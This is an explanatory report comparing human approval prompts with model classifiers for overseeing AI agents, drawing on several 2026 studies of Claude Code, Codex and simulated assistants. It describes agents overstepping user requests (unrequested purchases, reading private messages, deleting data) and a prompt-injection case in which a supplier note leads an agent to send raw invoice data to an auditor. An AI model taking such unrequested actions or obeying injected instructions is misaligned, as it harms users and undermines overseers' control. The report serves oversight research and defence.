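A model reviewer may be less independent of the agent than a person in some ways and more independent in others. Auto-review is itself a Codex agent, and Claude Code's classifier is by default a Claude model, so reviewer and agent could share blind spots that a person wouldn't have. But the user wants the task finished, as Mitchell and colleagues pointed out, and she reads the agent's own account of why a command is needed. Anthropic removes Claude's messages and the results of tool calls from what the classifier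 receives, so that Claude's arguments for a request can't influence the decision. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier was worse at catching actions that overstepped. OpenAI's reviewer does receive the agent's visible messages.

Replacing the human approver with a model most clearly changes who is responsible for the decision. OpenAI's logs can record approval decisions, and its reviewer model gives reasons (OpenAI, 2026), but responsibility falls on whoever put the model there. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) says he chose auto mode in June and accepted that "if it went wrong that was on me". He points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. For them, more of the responsibility seems to lie with Anthropic, or with an employer that left the default in place.

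A guardrail therefore replaced a human-in-the-loop control for the 717 requests that ended without involving the user. In the other three, Codex stopped and the decision went back to a person.

Developers can also leave the human decision until code is about to join the shared project. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that tries to minimise human review time without causing more incidents or having to undo more changes. Under its rule, "You land it, you own it", the person who adds the code to the project is responsible for it. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to a given part of a project, and where Claude may approve. That policy counts people separately from models, which the approval steps in OpenAI's and LangChain's toolkits cannot do.

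## Two experiments comparing human approval with other permission designs

A classifier that misses some dangerous actions may still be safer than a human reviewer who misses more. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people miss actions they should stop. Anthropic compared paid testers with the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people without a software background three ways to control an assistant that handled email, travel and money. When every action needed their approval, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and about 60% of the unrequested actions in Yan's.

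### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

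Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier. It published each reviewer's total and the number of cases where their decisions differed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

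The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Still, habit is the more obvious explanation for the decline.

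A blocking rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study. The classifier rarely blocked ordinary actions in Anthropic's March tests, so it probably wasn't refusing everything here either. The commands that should have been blocked were clearly dangerous, which presumably made them easier to catch than the real cases of overstepping in the March tests, where the classifier missed a larger share.

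Some people may also review more carefully than the average suggests. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and the new figures don't refute that. Some of the 143 testers who refused may have been reading every prompt, but one command per tester is not enough to distinguish careful people from lucky ones.

Willison (2026), the blogger who reproduced Summer Yue's posts about her inbox, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

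### Who may overrule whom

A company could use both reviewers. The table shows what would happen under two arrangements if each reviewer behaved as it did in the study.

*Either may block.* A command runs only if both the person and the classifier allow it. Together they stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so the person adds 0.6 percentage points and must keep answering prompts. If the person's catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so their catches mostly overlapped with the classifier's.

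*The person may overrule.* The classifier blocks first, and the person can lift any block. Only 137 commands (13%) stay blocked, because both the classifier and the person would stop them. The reviewers and their judgements are the same as before, but letting the person overrule the classifier unblocks 800 of the 937 commands it caught.

The second result depends on users approving a blocked command as readily as an ordinary one. They might not, because a user who has to lift a block knows that the command has already been flagged, while a tester in the study saw the dangerous command as one more routine prompt.

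An experiment on hidden errors suggests that such a warning helps, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a flaw that made the supplied checks fail in others, and had a flaw that the checks missed in the rest. People readily spotted the flaws that made a check fail, but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones. They caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a block could make a user careful about that command without making her careful about a later one that the classifier misses.

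False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, its false-alarm rate in the March tests. In 10,000 actions, it would block about 9 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. A user who lifted every block would be right about four times in five, and could easily learn to do so without checking.

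Auto mode falls between the two arrangements, because a user can lift most blocks during the conversation but not the block on sending code or secrets outside.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Yan's 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user asked for, even if they looked helpful.

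The participants worked under one of three designs:

- *Per-action approval* (34 people): the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- *Model review* (44 people): a model let some actions run and referred the others to the participant.
- *Self-written rules* (35 people): before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

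The table gives the share of participants who approved each overreach action when the assistant asked them.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Model review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
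| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Participants blocked 59.6% of overreach under per-action approval and 53.9% under model review. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan found that self-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the 20.1-point gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

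### What model review left to the user

In Yan's study, Claude Sonnet 5 assessed each action once, before participants took part. It could let an action run or refer it to the participant, but could not block it. It let 8 actions run and referred 10, including all 7 that overreached. Participants then approved those 7 actions 46% of the time.

The 53.9% therefore also reflects human approval, with a model deciding when to ask for it. If the model had blocked every action it referred to the user, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed: booking the airport ride, moving a promotional email to the bin and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

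This was a small test of letting a person overrule the model. Participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, and they received 10 prompts instead of 18. They still approved slightly more overreach than people who had to judge everything. But they overruled the model far less often than assumed in the calculation from Anthropic's table. If users lifted 46% of the classifier's 937 blocks, about 505 would remain instead of 137. This is only a rough indication, because approving travel insurance is very different from approving dangerous commands.

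### People wrote rules that said "ask"

Participants who wrote their own rules mostly chose to be consulted. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". A "never" rule is a guardrail in the narrow sense, while an "ask" rule is a trigger rule that sends the decision back to the person who wrote the rule.

The interruptions then did little to protect them. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them:

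- 199 led to a prompt, and people approved 133 of these.
- 31 met a "never" rule, which blocked them.
- 15 met an "allow" rule and ran.

So 148 actions went through, and a person had approved nine in ten of them at the time. Some approvals were for actions that the participant had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take. Participants who later chose "ask" for the relevant category received 56 prompts for such actions and approved 24 of them.

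Yan's experiment can't establish why this group approved so much. Anyone who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the more cautious decisions are missing from the approval rates. That can't account for the whole gap, because even counting the actions that rules blocked, 60% of all overreach went through in this group, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

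The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required, because a category such as deletion contained both useful and unwanted actions. That overlap doesn't explain why 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information, where every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing the tasks required. But they couldn't have known that in advance, so keeping the option open was reasonable.

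The study has other limits. Yan compared complete designs that differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar for the first 94 participants alone. The study covered a single scripted day, so it can't show whether people would improve their rules after using them for a month.

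### Why the two blocking rates differ so much

People refused the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment far less often than the requests in Yan's, most of which concerned minor oversteps. One would expect the opposite, so part of the reason must lie in how the requests reached them.

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, while some testers had answered more than 50 prompts. Fatigue could explain why the testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5%, but not why it started so far below 60%.

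The tasks differed more. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions about the assistant's actions, as if supervising someone new. Anthropic's testers were there to code, and the prompts interrupted them.

The prompts were also worded differently. Yan's participants saw "Read your private messages", which states the consequence, while a permission prompt in a coding tool typically shows only the command. That problem led to some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

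Bad actions were also much rarer in Anthropic's study, with one per session compared with 7 in 18 in the other experiment. People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which reducing the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the same problem among trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers.

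Finally, nobody in either study had anything real to lose. This may have mattered more for Anthropic's testers, who could reasonably assume that the test environment was disposable. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% figure could therefore understate how carefully people protect their own files.

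The 60% figure has a different weakness, because it includes overreach that people didn't mind. Most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport. With that action excluded, those under per-action approval blocked 68% of the remaining overreaching actions.

The two studies differ in all these respects and in whom they recruited, so comparing them can't show how much each difference affected the results. Neither figure is a general rate at which humans block actions. The two figures are close to the rates of the two reviewers in the purchasing example, where only one reviewer was worth asking. Whether a company's approver resembles that reviewer or the other may depend as much on her task and her screen as on her character.

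### What users approve and reject in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, so they evidently don't agree to everything they're shown. But users often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

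A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) fits this reading. While an agent is working, 65% said they step in when it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan shows where the agent is heading, which a single command usually doesn't.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be chance. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code looked more closely at some requests, including destructive commands.

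Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the users had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

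These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally harmful. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of which involved serious harm, and the safety systems caught all six. If they flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the percentages alone don't rule it out. Users also chose their own mode, and those with the riskiest work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

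### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee agents get worse at it, and that today's agents contribute to the decline. Catching a dangerous action takes attention and knowledge of the work. A developer who leaves the coding to an agent practises less, and long stretches without a problem make it hard to stay alert, so she becomes less able to recognise the agent's rare serious mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, writing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

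The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers train models on people's reactions and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next review even more superficial.

Neither experiment tests this argument. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions and looks like habit or fatigue, which a break might fix, whereas lost skill would take months to show. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of chatbots. They describe the feedback loop as a possibility but did not measure it.

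The study of hidden code flaws supports part of the argument, because an overseer's skill seems to matter. People who rated themselves advanced in the programming language Python fixed 57% of the hidden flaws, while beginners fixed 17%. But Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and success. Heavy users were no worse at finding flaws, though a single measurement can't show whether they had once been better.

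One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This is a fair reply, but there is some sign that users are adapting. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users more often turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent. These users seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, which might be a sensible use of limited attention or the start of the decline that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

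Their remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. They also propose training people to recognise their own lapses, but awareness of risk may not be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier use of agents could lead people both to learn of problems and to review less closely, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

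Another proposal is to plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether the overseer notices. Anthropic's swapped prompt was in effect a canary. Canaries may be better for measuring attention than improving it, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that an employer could use such tests to watch its staff.

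### Prompts that show the consequence

A better approval prompt could help even a tired reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In its main example, a user wants an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a normal approval prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

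The redesigned prompt quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and describes the combined effect of the agent's steps, which is that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. It links this description to a record of those steps that comes from monitoring software rather than the agent's own account.

They tested four versions on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each.

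| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

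Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The redesign brought no improvement when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests under each version. Half of the requests were harmful, so reviewers had reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main risk when harmful requests are rare, as they are in practice.

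Better prompts also take longer to read. A person would spend a little over three hours on the 720 approval requests in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex at 16 seconds each, and more than six and a half hours at 33 seconds each. A prompt like this is practical only if the trigger rule requires approval for few actions.

The monitoring software can also act without a reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions automatically, two agents under attack carried out harmful actions in 13 of 240 runs, compared with 110 when the system approved everything. The agents completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks, down from 214. Because the baseline had no review, the comparison doesn't show that the software does better than a person reading its findings. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the software lacks evidence, rather than blocking them.

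Yan's proposals concern the permission rules more than the approval prompts. Before a user chooses "ask", the interface could show how many decisions she would then have to make. If she always approves messages to one person, it could also offer a rule for that recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Yan's version asks the user to confirm the new rule, but this helps only if she reads that request more carefully than the earlier ones.

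For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. In Baum and Laux's terms, this turns her from a gate into a switch. She no longer has to click to approve every harmless action, but if she is looking elsewhere during the countdown, an unwanted action will go through and she will have to notice and undo it.
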